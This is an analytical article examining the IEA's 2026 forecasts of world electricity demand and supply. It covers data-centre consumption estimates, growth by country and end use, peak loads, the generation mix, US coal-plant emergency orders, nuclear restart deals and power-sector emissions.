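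The IEA describes the 2035 figures as exploratory, because forecasts of chip and server production extend only three to five years ahead. It also warns that slow grid connections and shortages of equipment such as transformers and gas turbines could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity expected by 2030 in the Base case.

In the Base case, data centres' electricity consumption grows by about 240 TWh in the United States and about 175 TWh in China by 2030. The two countries account for nearly 80% of the global growth in data centres' consumption. Even so, data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand over the period.

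The IEA's projection for the US was lower than the laboratory's. It showed data centres' electricity use rising from 183 TWh in 2024 to 426 TWh in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate would put use at about 320 TWh in 2028, just under the bottom of the laboratory's range. The two teams used similar methods, but the laboratory's estimate was already 22 TWh higher for 2023.

Official statistics can't settle that disagreement, because very few governments require operators to report their electricity use. All the global figures for past years are estimates from models. The IEA found that the better global studies and the totals from companies' own data were close to its figure, which is some reassurance. But a forecast that looks accurate may only agree with a later estimate built the same way.

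### How a bottom-up estimate works

The IEA's model builds its total from individual pieces of equipment, which is why researchers call the method "bottom-up". It has four main steps:

1. Count the servers in use, by adding up shipments over past years and removing machines that have reached the end of their lives.
2. Find how much power each type of server draws at full load and when idle.
3. Estimate average utilisation, the share of the servers' computing capacity in use, and from it their average power draw.
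4. Add storage and network equipment, then multiply by power usage effectiveness to include cooling and other overheads.

The third step uses a simple formula:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

The analysts apply it separately to businesses' own data centres, shared sites and hyperscale sites in each region, because these differ in how busy and efficient they are.

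A company that buys 10,000 servers a year and keeps each for five years has 50,000 in use. Each draws 500 watts at most and 175 watts when idle. At 40% utilisation, the average draw is 175 + 0.4 × 325, or 305 watts, so the servers together draw 15.25 megawatts. Storage and network equipment might add 2.5 megawatts, for a total of 17.75 megawatts. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, the sites draw about 23 megawatts and use about 0.2 TWh a year.

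If the company kept its servers for six years instead of five while buying the same number each year, it would eventually have 60,000 in use and consume 20% more electricity. In the real forecast's Base case, the number of servers rises by more than 60% by 2030, and about a third of that increase comes from owners keeping them longer.

The worldwide figures also depend on how much of their capacity data centres use. In the IEA's tables, installed capacity rises from 97 GW in 2024 to 226 GW in 2030. Data centres with 226 GW of capacity would use almost 2,000 TWh a year if they ran at full power all the time. The IEA's projection is less than half of that because it assumes that they draw 48% of their installed capacity on average, a figure known as the load factor.

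### Estimates from connection requests

Utilities and grid operators often base their forecasts on the power that developers have requested. They add up the requests, decide what share is credible and convert the result into expected demand.

Forecasts that add up developers' requests for power tend to be too high. Some requests are speculative or duplicate applications for projects that developers are unlikely to build. A request also usually reflects the most power a finished site might need, but operators install equipment gradually and may never fill the building. For example, a site that requests 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh a year at full draw. If the developer has filled only half the site by 2030, and the equipment runs at the IEA's average load factor, it will use about 2.1 TWh.

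Electricity use can also grow without a new connection request. An operator that replaces old servers with AI servers may use more of its existing connection. A developer that builds its own power plant may not apply for a grid connection at all.

Counting servers avoids the duplicates that arise when a company applies to several utilities for one project, because each server can be installed only once. Chip production also limits how fast the total can rise. But errors in the method's inputs multiply. Mills also worked bottom-up, multiplying the number of machines by their power and hours of use. His estimate was about eight times too high because he had the wrong power for mainframes and PCs and the wrong number of web servers.

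Bottom-up forecasts also tend to miss turning points. The Berkeley laboratory's 2016 projection was too low because the savings of previous years did not continue and demand growth sped up. A forecast could likewise prove too high if AI companies stopped buying servers. The IEA's Base case uses industry projections to 2028 and assumes that the trend continues to 2030, so there is little direct evidence for its figures after 2028.

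The IEA's method is also weak on location. It divides the world's servers among regions using sales data and measures of how digital each economy is, which is too coarse for planning a substation. Connection requests include a site and a maximum load, so a utility needs them to plan its local grid even if it believes only some of them.

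## The February 2026 demand forecast by country and by use

In *Electricity 2026*, the IEA forecasts that the world will use about 5,400 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. Nearly half of the increase is in China, and most of it comes from factories, vehicles, air conditioners and household and office equipment. Data centres are another source of new demand.

### How 3.6% a year becomes 1,100 TWh

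The IEA forecasts that electricity demand will grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, or 3.56% a year (3.6% when rounded). The increase averages 1,080 TWh a year, which the IEA rounds to 1,100. At a steady growth rate, the annual increase would rise from about 1,000 TWh in 2026 to almost 1,160 TWh in 2030, because each year's growth applies to a larger total.

Over the previous decade, the world added an average of 700 TWh a year. The agency puts the increase in annual additions at 50%, though its rounded figures give 57%. The growth rate rises by much less, from 2.8% to 3.6%. The IEA's executive summary describes annual demand growth as "50% higher on average", which could refer to either measure. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* applies the 50% to the growth rate, which would be correct only if demand had previously grown by 2.4%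 a year.

The two comparisons differ because demand now starts from a higher level. If demand grew by 2.8% a year over the past decade, the world used about 21,400 TWh in 2015 and added 600 TWh in the following year. The same rate would add 790 TWh to today's total in a year, and an average of 835 TWh a year through 2030. Even at an unchanged growth rate, the world would therefore add about a fifth more electricity each year than in the past decade. Only the increase from 835 to 1,080 TWh a year comes from faster growth.

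The forecast thus requires five years in a row that are, on average, nearly as strong as 2024, when demand rose by 1,150 TWh.

### Growth by country

| | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Share of world increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,611 | 48% | 4.9% |
| India | about 570 | 11% | 6.4% |
| United States | 426 | 8% | 1.9% |
| Southeast Asia | about 420 | 8% | 5.3% |
| European Union | 295 | 5% | 2.3% |
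| Middle East | 201 | 4% | 2.8% |
| Africa | 167 | 3% | 3.9% |
| Rest of the world | about 700 | 13% | about 2% |

The IEA expects China's electricity demand to grow more slowly than the 6.5% a year it averaged over the past decade. The yearly increase still rises from 450 to 520 TWh because total demand is larger. Over five years, China adds slightly more demand than the European Union now uses in a year.

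The forecast yearly increase in world electricity demand is about 380 TWh larger than in the past decade. Rich countries contribute around 180 TWh of that difference, or almost half, although they account for about a fifth of the total increase. China contributes only 70 TWh. If the recovery in rich countries fails, world demand will still grow, but not much faster than before.

The IEA's forecast for India depends on the weather returning to normal. Indian demand rose by only 1.4% in 2025, which the IEA says was the weakest year since at least 1972 apart from the pandemic. Demand had grown by 5.8% in the first four months, before an early monsoon reduced the use of air conditioners and irrigation pumps. Industry also slowed. The agency forecast that growth would rebound to 6.9% in 2026, and in July it still expected 7%.

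Supply shortages could also limit the growth of India's electricity consumption. Plans led by the country's Central Electricity Authority suggest that Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, could fall more than 38 TWh short of its needs in 2030, equivalent to almost 7% of the increase the IEA expects for the whole country.

The IEA expects electricity demand in Southeast Asia to grow by 5.3% a year, faster than in 2025 but below the 6% average of the past decade. Indonesia accounts for 38% of the expected growth and Viet Nam for 26%. Demand in the region is volatile. In Viet Nam, it grew by 12.6% in 2024 but by just under 3% in 2025, when the weather was milder.

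Africa adds little to the growth in global demand, although around 600 million people south of the Sahara lack reliable electricity. Consumption per person in sub-Saharan Africa has stayed roughly flat for 30 years. The IEA expects the whole continent to use 968 TWh in 2030, about as much as the world's data centres.

### Growth by use

Buildings account for 49% of the increase, or about 2,640 TWh. The IEA attributes almost half of this to air conditioning, data centres and heat pumps together. It estimated in April 2026 that data centres will add 465 TWh, which leaves about 800 TWh for air conditioning and heat pumps.

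| Use | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 465 | about 9% |
| Air conditioning and heat pumps | about 800 | about 15% |
| Other uses in buildings | about 1,380 | about 25% |
| Transport | at least 540 | just over 10% |
| Industry, agriculture and other | about 2,200 | about 40% |

Other uses in buildings include fridges, washing machines, cookers, lights and office equipment. Together they add about three times as much demand as data centres, mainly because more households in developing countries can afford appliances.

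Transport's forecast share of demand growth is about double its share over the past five years. Transport already provided over 10% of the increase in 2025, according to the IEA, so the forecast does not require another jump. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that electric vehicles used 38% more electricity that year than in 2024. China accounts for well over half of the forecast increase in transport's electricity use. The agency expects the number of electric cars and plug-in hybrids there to triple by 2030, with charging adding about 260 TWh and trains and other electric transport roughly another 80 TWh.

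Some of this electricity replaces other fuels. A driver who switches from a petrol car to an electric one uses more electricity but less energy overall, because electric motors waste much less energy as heat. Partly for this reason, the IEA expects electricity demand to grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand. It expects electricity's share of the energy that consumers use to rise from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030.

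### China's factories

The IEA expects industrial demand to grow faster than in the past decade, especially in light industry. China's industries outside the heavy sector are expected to add close to 1,000 TWh of annual demand by 2030, more than twice as much as all the world's data centres will add.

Light industry here means all industry except iron and steel, chemicals, and cement and similar minerals, which the IEA counts as heavy industry. It includes food, textiles, machinery, cars, batteries and solar panels, but also metals such as aluminium, which takes huge amounts of electricity to smelt. Heavy industry accounted for 15–20% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand in the 2010s, but accounts for only about 6% in the forecast.

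China's light industry is one of the less certain parts of the forecast, because some of its recent growth came from factories that made more than they could sell. At the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers held an estimated 165 GW of unsold solar modules, 15% more than the solar capacity rich countries added that year. Factory prices have fallen year on year since October 2022. In 2025 the government began a campaign against what it calls "involution", in which companies keep expanding and cutting prices instead of improving their products.

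China's production of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, fell in 2025 for the first time since 2013. The largest producers discussed a $7 billion fund to buy and close a third of the country's capacity.

The IEA treats these cuts as a short-term correction. If it is wrong and China's light industry adds a quarter less demand than expected, the shortfall will be about 250 TWh, which is more than the forecast growth in demand from all data centres in the United States.

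### Air conditioning and peak load

Air conditioning accounts for over 20% of the growth in India's demand to 2030, or about 115 TWh, up from 15% over the past five years. In China it adds roughly 160 TWh. These amounts are small compared with the world total, but air conditioning affects power systems more than its total consumption suggests because people across a region turn on their air conditioners at the same time.

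China's peak load reached a record 1,508 GW on 17 July 2025, up 3.9% from the 2024 peak. The country's eastern grid reached its own record of 442 GW on 21 August, including over 160 GW for cooling. Cooling in eastern China at that peak used about three times as much power as the world's data centres, which averaged about 55 GW that year.

Such peaks also depend heavily on temperature. In Guangdong, a southern province whose load peaked at 164 GW in 2025, every degree above 35°C adds 3 to 5 GW. A day at 38°C therefore needs 9 to 15 GW more than a day at 35°C, and the province must have enough power plants and lines to meet that demand even if such days come only a few times a year.

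India's peak load rose 54%, from 162 GW in 2017 to 250 GW in 2024. In Uttar Pradesh, one extra degree now adds five times as much to the peak as it did in 2017, because many more homes have air conditioners. The state's highest load in 2025 was under 31.5 GW, but the IEA estimates that it could have exceeded 32.5 GW if the summer had been as hot as in 2024.

High demand is also becoming concentrated in fewer hours. On the grid that serves southern India, load was at or above 80% of the yearly peak for two thirds of the hours in 2017, but it is now that high for only 17%, or about 1,500 hours a year. More of the equipment that meets the peak therefore stands idle for most of the year. Some of the change occurred because power cuts, which used to hold down demand at the busiest times, have become much rarer.

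India can reduce the cost by moving electricity between regions, since they do not all peak at the same time. In 2025 the western grid reached its highest load in February, the southern one in March and the northern one in June. The record loads of the five regional grids add up to 279 GW, but the national peak that year was 241 GW. By sharing power, the regions could meet the national peak with up to 38 GW less generating capacity than if each supplied itself.

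### Data centres in the world and US totals

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That increase of 465 TWh is 8.6% of the projected 5,395 TWh growth in world demand. In the United States, data centres account for about half of the projected 426 TWh increase in demand.

Both shares are correct because data centres are much more concentrated in the United States than electricity demand growth in general. The country accounts for about 46% of the world's data-centre growth (213 of 465 TWh) but only 7.9% of the growth in total demand (426 of 5,395 TWh). Its share of data-centre growth is 5.8 times its share of total growth, so data centres matter 5.8 times as much there as in the world as a whole:

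8.6% × (46% ÷ 7.9%) ≈ 50%

Outside the United States, data centres add around 250 TWh to an increase of nearly 5,000 TWh, or about 5%.

Chinese data centres add about 160 TWh, three quarters as much as American ones, but this is only 6% of the growth in China's demand, because total growth there is six times as large as in the United States. According to the IEA, data centres account for more than half of the increase in Japan, where total demand grows slowly, and for as much as a fifth in Malaysia.

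The pattern was the same in 2025, when data centres added 70 TWh to electricity demand worldwide. They accounted for about 9% of the global increase but around half of the increase in the United States.

Data centres account for a somewhat larger share of the acceleration in world electricity demand than of its total growth. The IEA's estimates of past growth rates imply that data centres added about 30 TWh a year between 2015 and 2025. The IEA expects them to add 93 TWh a year to 2030. This rise of a little over 60 TWh is about a sixth of the 380 TWh increase in the world's annual demand growth.

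An error in the data-centre forecast would barely change growth in world electricity demand but could greatly change growth in American demand. In the agency's Headwinds and Lift-Off cases, data centres use 669 and 1,264 TWh in 2030. If these totals were used in the February forecast and everything else stayed the same, world demand would grow by between 3.4% and 3.8% a year. If the United States accounted for 46% of the difference, its demand would grow by between 1.4% and 2.6% a year.

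### Why data centres strain local grids

National figures also don't show differences within countries. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses as much electricity as 3.5 million electric cars, if each car uses 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Drivers would buy those cars over several years and charge them across a large area, whereas the data centre draws all its power at one site. It would add 0.2% to the average load of the United States, but 20% to the peak load of a utility that currently peaks at 5 GW.

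Data centres also tend to cluster. The IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) found that nearly all planned capacity in Northern Virginia is in or next to the existing cluster, the most important in the world. In Texas, most new capacity is forming new clusters, some of them far from large cities.

Developers of AI data centres can choose locations more freely, since training a model does not require users nearby. Even so, Spencer and Singh examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States and found that 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. The sites are designed for between 600 megawatts and 5 gigawatts, and many will draw far more power than the neighbouring city.

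The speed of data centre construction makes grid planning harder. The completed capacity of these 21 sites tripled in 18 months, to over 6 GW. A data centre can open in two to three years, according to the IEA, while power plants and transmission lines often take longer. A utility may therefore have to start building before it knows whether a data centre will arrive or how much power it will use. Demand from air conditioners and electric cars grows more gradually, so utilities can adjust their plans as sales figures come in.

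AI sites can also change their power draw suddenly, because the chips in a large cluster all compute and then pause at the same time. Spencer and Singh report swings of tens of megawatts, around half of a site's capacity, in less than a second. Such swings can disturb the voltage for other customers unless batteries or other equipment smooth them.

### Will electricity demand outgrow the economy?

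The IEA expects electricity demand to grow faster than the world economy through 2030. It says this happened in 2024 for the first time in three decades, apart from years affected by crises such as the 2008–2009 recession and the pandemic. Demand grew 4.4% in 2024, while world GDP grew 3.3%.

In 2025 GDP grew by 3.1% and electricity demand by just under 3%. The agency calls this a "slight reversal" and attributes it to the weather. The reversal was small, since about 40 TWh more consumption would have kept demand growing as fast as GDP.

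Weather only weakly explains the gap, however. Cooling degree days, a measure of the need for air conditioning, fell by 6% worldwide, but cold weather increased the use of electric heating. The IEA later put the net effect of temperature on demand from buildings at less than 10 TWh. That estimate excludes the irrigation pumping that Indian farmers did not need during the wet summer, but for weather to explain the gap, this reduction would have to account for most of it.

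A slowdown in industry had a larger effect. Electricity demand from Chinese industry grew by 5.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. If it had grown by 5.1% again in 2025, China alone would have used about 75 TWh more, and world demand would again have grown faster than GDP. The demand chapter of *Electricity 2026* names industry as a main cause of the slower growth, along with milder weather, but the executive summary mentions only weather when it discusses GDP.

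The weather also casts some doubt on whether 2024, the only normal year in which demand clearly outgrew the economy, marked a change in trend. Heatwaves raised consumption that year. To explain the whole difference between demand growth and GDP growth, they would have had to add about 290 TWh, a quarter of the year's increase in demand. That seems a lot, but a smaller effect would still have exaggerated any change in trend.

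The forecast has more support than these two years alone. Replacing petrol cars and gas boilers with electric cars and heat pumps raises electricity demand even without economic growth. In China, electricity demand has grown faster than GDP since 2020. If world GDP keeps growing by 3.1% a year, global electricity demand would still keep pace with it even if demand in 2030 were about 745 TWh below the IEA's forecast. Demand would therefore grow faster than the economy even without any growth from data centres.

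The result depends on China, which uses about a third of the world's electricity but produces only about a fifth of its GDP. Fast growth there raises world electricity demand more than world GDP. The forecast implies that demand in the rest of the world will grow by 2.8% a year. GDP there also grows more slowly than the world average, so electricity demand and GDP outside China would probably rise at about the same pace. The IEA expects demand in India to grow in line with GDP. In the United States and the European Union, it expects demand growth to move closer to economic growth after many years well below it.

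## The February 2026 supply forecast and its emissions

The IEA expects renewables to supply most of the extra electricity the world will use by 2030, with gas and nuclear supplying the rest. It expects coal-fired generation to fall slightly and the power sector's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions to stay near 13,900 million tonnes a year, even though demand grows by 19%.

### How the forecast adds up

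The IEA's tables break down generation as follows:

| Source | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Change (TWh) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 10,734 | 16,059 | +5,325 | 8.4% |
| Gas | 6,805 | 7,731 | +926 | 2.6% |
| Nuclear | 2,850 | 3,279 | +429 | 2.8% |
| Coal | 10,760 | 10,284 | −476 | −0.9% |
| Oil, waste and other | 852 | 521 | −331 | −9.4% |
| Total | 32,001 | 37,875 | +5,874 | 3.4% |

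On average, renewables add 1,065 TWh a year, gas 185 and nuclear 86, while coal loses 95 and the last group 66. The text of the IEA's supply chapter, *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records*, gives roughly 1,050 TWh for renewables, and the executive summary gives about 1,000 TWh.

Generation grows by 5,874 TWh and demand by 5,395 TWh. The 479 TWh difference is the rise in power stations' own use and losses.

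Renewables and nuclear power together add 5,754 TWh, more than the increase in demand. Gas also grows, but most of its increase makes up for the decline of coal and oil.

The forecast has solar power adding just over 600 TWh a year for five years, about the same as the 620 TWh it added in 2025. The other renewables, mainly wind and hydropower, would have to add about 440 TWh a year. That is slightly more than the 415 TWh they added in 2024 and far more than the roughly 255 TWh they added in 2025, when Europe had weak winds and little rain. Wind is less certain than solar, because solar is already growing at the necessary pace.

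### Renewables overtake coal, but coal stays the largest single source

Renewable sources can together generate more electricity than coal even if each one generates less. In 2025 they generated 26 TWh less than coal, a gap equal to about seven hours of world electricity generation. The IEA expects renewables to supply 42% of the world's electricity by 2030, and coal 27%.

Solar is forecast to be the largest renewable source in 2030, supplying about 15% of electricity, or 5,700 TWh. That is a little over half of coal's output and less than that of gas. The IEA expects solar to pass wind and nuclear power in 2026 and hydropower by 2029.

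### What the 2025 data showed

In February the IEA described coal-fired generation in 2025 as broadly flat, and its tables showed a fall of 0.3%. The IEA's later *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) put the fall at around 0.5%. The decline was the first since the pandemic year of 2020, and the first outside a crisis since 2015. The two estimates differ by only about 25 TWh, but they leave open whether renewables passed coal in 2025 or fell just short.

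The later review puts the 2025 mix at 34% coal, 34% renewables, 21% gas and about 9% nuclear. Renewables and nuclear together reached 43%, compared with 42% in the February report. Their combined output also grew by more than total generation did.

Coal-fired output fell in China and India in the same year for the first time in five decades, partly because demand grew more slowly in both countries. One more percentage point of demand growth in China would have required another 92 TWh, more than the fall in the world's coal-fired output. One year of decline is therefore weak evidence that coal has peaked.

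In the United States coal-fired generation rose by 13% and gas-fired generation fell by 3.6%, mainly because gas was more expensive than in 2024.

### China, India and Southeast Asia

The four largest power systems are heading in different directions:

| | Solar and wind share, 2025 | Solar and wind share, 2030 | Coal-fired output, yearly change to 2030 | CO2 emissions, yearly change to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
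| China | 22% | 37% | flat or slightly down | −0.2% |
| India | 14% | 24% | +2.5% | +2.4% |
| United States | 18% | 23% | −6.3% | −1.4% |
| European Union | 30% | 46% | −16% | −11% |

China's power plants burn more than half of the coal used to generate electricity worldwide, so the world forecast depends on China. The IEA expects low-emissions sources to meet all of the growth in Chinese demand. Solar adds 320 to 360 TWh a year, similar to the 360 TWh it added in 2025, and covers around 60% of the growth. Wind output rises by 13% a year and nuclear output by 5.9%. According to the supply chapter, wind power will grow more in China than "globally". This is impossible, so the agency presumably meant the rest of the world.

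Coal fills the gap between China's demand and its low-emissions supply, so a small error in forecasting either has a large effect on the coal forecast. If light industry used 250 TWh less than forecast in 2030 and coal plants absorbed the whole difference, emissions would be about 240 million tonnes lower, which would double the global fall the IEA forecasts.

India's electricity demand is growing too fast for low-emissions sources to meet all of the increase. The IEA expects solar to meet about half of it and coal a quarter, with wind, nuclear, hydropower and gas meeting the rest. Coal's share of generation falls from around 70% to 60%, although coal plants generate about 13% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. Even with more coal power, solar generation would have to rise by roughly 60 TWh a year, almost double the record increase of 33 TWh in 2025.

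In Southeast Asia, coal and gas each meet about 35% of the growth in demand and solar only 15%. Coal already supplies 48% of the region's electricity, up from 37% a decade ago. By 2030 the region's electricity will be the most carbon-intensive of any the IEA compares, ahead of India's.

### The European Union

The IEA expects renewables to meet all of the EU's demand growth and replace more than half of its coal-fired generation by 2030. Wind becomes the largest source, with 25% of generation, and solar supplies 20%. Renewables and nuclear power together reach 84%.

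Weather can delay this. In 2025 solar output rose by 22%, but hydropower fell by around 13% and wind by 2.6%. Gas plants made up much of the difference, and coal-fired generation fell by only 6%, compared with more than 20% a year in 2023 and 2024. The forecast is for wind output to grow by 10% a year from this low level, so a return to normal winds would provide part of the increase without any new turbines.

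If European industry does not recover as the demand forecast assumes, fossil fuel generation will decline faster. Gas and coal plants will probably lose output first because, unlike wind and solar farms, they have to pay for fuel.

### The United States

The IEA expects gas to supply the largest part of the growth in US generation, followed by solar. It forecasts that gas-fired output will grow by 3% a year, up from 2.1% over the previous five years, and that solar output will grow by 10% a year. Solar will still supply only 11% of US electricity in 2030 under this forecast, about half its share in China or the EU.

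Federal policy is one reason. The IEA expects the United States to install almost 250 GW of renewables between 2026 and 2030, nearly 50% less than it previously forecast. Between the two forecasts, President Trump signed several executive orders against the industry, and Congress phased out tax credits for wind and solar in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025.

Which power plants supply data centres depends on more than the data centres' demand. Under the earlier renewables forecast, the United States would have needed much less additional gas to meet the same demand.

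### US coal retirements and the federal orders

The coal forecast depends on when old plants close, and US closures have slowed. At the start of 2025, operators planned to retire 8.5 GW of coal capacity that year. They retired 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, according to the EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). They delayed retiring another 4.8 GW and cancelled plans to retire the other 1.1 GW.

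EIA data show that the operators of three plants, totalling 2.2 GW, chose to postpone closure. Federal orders from the Department of Energy (DOE) kept the remaining capacity, about 2.6 GW, open.

The department uses section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows it to order a plant to stay available during an emergency. An order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can issue another when it expires. DOE's (2026) list includes orders for six coal plants in Michigan, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. POWER's *DOE has issued more than 40 Section 202(c) emergency orders* cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the first orders, in May 2025, were a novel use of the law. Grid operators had not asked for the orders, and had not identified reliability risks from the plants' retirements when they approved them.

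The longest dispute concerns the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which was due to close in May 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order to keep the plant open. The judges wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the ...", as quoted by Howland (2026) in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*. The decision was unanimous and the first defeat for these orders, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*.

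The department asked the full court to rehear the case and, on 13 November, issued a seventh order for the Campbell coal plant (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). In December, the court rejected the department's bid to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

Campbell's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to Walton's (2026) *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The DOE's *Energy Secretary Saves Midwest from Losing Critical Coal Generation* defends the orders by noting that the plant ran daily during Winter Storm Fern. Environmental groups reply that nobody has shown that the plant prevented a power cut. A plant that runs in a storm may only replace a slightly more expensive one, so the department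 would also need to show that the region would have had too little spare capacity without it.

The department also says more than 17 GW of coal capacity was "saved from going offline" in 2025. The EIA's figures for delayed and cancelled retirements that year total 5.9 GW, so the department may be counting plants that were due to close after 2025.

By April 2026 the orders had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 GW of power plants, according to POWER. At half of full output, those plants would generate about 19 TWh a year. US coal-fired generation rose by roughly 90 TWh in 2025, so most of the increase must have come from other plants, which ran more because gas was expensive.

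The orders could matter more if they continue to 2030. Campbell headed the EIA's list of retirements for 2026, according to Enerdata's *US EIA expects 11 GW US coal and gas fired power plants*, but the latest order runs until February 2027. If US coal-fired output stayed at its 2025 level instead of falling, it would be about 210 TWh higher in 2030 than the IEA forecasts. If this coal replaced gas, emissions would be about 100 million tonnes higher, which is a lot for the United States but less than 1% of the world total.

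### Why nuclear output is at a record

The world's nuclear reactors generated 1.2% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA attributes the increase mainly to higher output in France, new reactors in China and other countries, and restarts in Japan, which shut its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Asia accounted for nearly all of the net increase of 33 TWh. Output fell by 8 TWh in Europe as a whole, despite the French gains, and was flat in the Americas.

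The IEA expects nuclear generation to grow faster, by an average of 86 TWh a year, with around 40% of the increase in China. China plans to open almost 30 GW of reactors by 2030. Running 90% of the time, these would generate about 235 TWh a year, but many will open too late to contribute fully by then. India, Korea and Japan add most of the rest, while output in the United States and the EU hardly changes. In July the IEA expected delays to new reactors and maintenance outages to slow growth in 2026, before output rises by more than 4% in 2027.

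### What technology companies' reactor deals can supply by 2030

Technology companies have signed several agreements with nuclear developers to secure low-emissions power for their data centres. A contract with a reactor that is already running changes who gets the electricity without adding any. The deals that add supply before 2030 involve restarting closed reactors or building small ones, mostly small modular reactors, which developers hope to assemble largely from factory-made parts. The February report lists these US projects, most of which have the backing of technology companies:

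| Project | Size (MW) | Company or investor involved | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania (restart) | 880 | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (restart) | 624 | Google | early 2029 |
| Oklo Aurora, Idaho | 50–75 | developer aims to supply data centres | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Kairos Hermes 2, Tennessee | up to 50 | Google | 2030 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 345 | Bill Gates, founder | 2030 |
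| X-energy, Texas | 320 | Amazon, with the chemical company Dow | 2030s |

The two restarts would generate about 12 TWh a year at 90% of full output. If the Oklo, Kairos and TerraPower reactors also opened on time and ran at the same rate, the total would be about 16 TWh. US data centres are set to use 213 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, so these projects together would cover around 7% of the increase.

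The IEA seems to expect even less. It forecasts that US nuclear output will grow by 0.3% a year, adding about 12 TWh by 2030, roughly the output of the two restarts. In the supply chapter, it expects new small reactors to start up just after the forecast period, although some developers have announced earlier dates.

The deals could matter more after 2030. Google's agreement with Kairos, for example, aims for 500 megawatts by 2035. Commitments to buy the power also make it easier for developers to finance a first reactor. But data centres that open before 2030 will need other sources, which in the IEA's forecast for the United States are mainly gas and solar.

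### Why emissions stay flat while demand grows

Power plants' emissions equal the electricity they generate multiplied by its carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour. The IEA expects intensity to fall by 3.7% a year, from 435 grams in 2025 to 360 grams in 2030. Generation grows by 3.4% a year, so the two changes nearly cancel out:

1.034 × 0.963 ≈ 0.996

Emissions are therefore forecast to fall by about 0.4% a year, from 13,886 to 13,644 million tonnes. Over the past decade, emissions intensity fell by only about 1.5% a year, and emissions rose by 13%.

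Fossil fuels and waste generate about 120 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, but emissions still fall because gas replaces coal and oil. Coal plants emit roughly 950 grams per kilowatt-hour, oil plants 700 and gas plants 450. At these rates, burning less coal cuts emissions by about 450 million tonnes and burning less oil cuts them by about 230 million, while burning more gas adds around 420 million. The net fall is about 270 million tonnes, close to the IEA's 242 million. These rates cover only chimney emissions, so they exclude methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

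The world total also hides large differences between regions:

| | CO2 from electricity, 2025 (million tonnes) | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 9,213 | 9,362 | +149 |
| Americas | 1,979 | 1,825 | −154 |
| Middle East | 854 | 856 | +2 |
| Europe | 758 | 470 | −288 |
| Eurasia | 599 | 632 | +33 |
| Africa | 482 | 499 | +17 |
| World | 13,886 | 13,644 | −242 |

Europe's emissions are only about 5% of the world total, but they fall by more than that total does, because emissions elsewhere rise slightly. In the Middle East, gas replaces so much oil that emissions stay flat while generation grows by 14%.

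### What would end the plateau

A shortfall in renewables would be the most serious threat. If renewables grew by 10% less than forecast and coal made up the difference, emissions in 2030 would be about 2% above their 2025 level. Emissions would also rise, by around 1.6%, if carbon intensity kept falling at the 2025 rate of 3% a year instead of falling faster.

Higher demand from data centres would have a smaller effect. In the IEA's Lift-Off case, data centres use about 310 TWh more in 2030 than in the main projection. If gas plants supplied all of the extra power, world emissions would be about 1% higher, but still slightly below their 2025 level.

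The IEA warns that heatwaves, cold spells, economic shocks and droughts that reduce hydropower could raise emissions in individual years. In July 2026 it forecast that emissions would rise 1% that year, partly because some countries had switched from gas to coal, and then plateau in 2027.

### The IEA's record on solar, coal and emissions

Critics have long accused the IEA of underestimating solar power. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, became known for charts comparing the solar additions projected in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. Edition after edition projected that additions would level off, but they kept rising. The IEA usually defends itself by saying that the *Outlook* contains scenarios, not forecasts.

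That defence does not apply to *Electricity 2026*, whose solar forecast has a similar pattern. Solar generation grew by 450 TWh in 2024 and 620 TWh in 2025, and *Electricity 2026* forecasts that it will grow by little more than 600 TWh a year until 2030. If the yearly addition instead rose by 10% a year, solar would generate about 1,000 TWh more in 2030 than the IEA expects. If all of that replaced coal, emissions would be about 7% lower.

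A flat yearly addition is a low estimate for solar, because its costs keep falling, even though there are reasons for caution this time. A change of policy can quickly reduce expected construction, as the US forecast shows, and solar farms also need grid connections.

Other critics, including the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, think the agency expects fossil fuels to decline too soon. Its forecasts of power-sector emissions give them some support. In an earlier edition, the agency predicted that emissions would plateau over the three years to 2025, according to BusinessGreen's *IEA: CO2 from global power generation set to plateau*. Emissions instead rose by about 1.5% in 2023 and 1.4% in 2024 before levelling off.

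The 2024 edition's forecasts were further off. The agency described emissions as in "structural decline" and expected them to fall 2% that year, according to International Intrigue's *The IEA’s electricity report just dropped*. It also expected low-emissions sources to supply almost half of the world's electricity by 2026. They supplied 42–43% in 2025, and the agency now expects them to reach half only in 2030.

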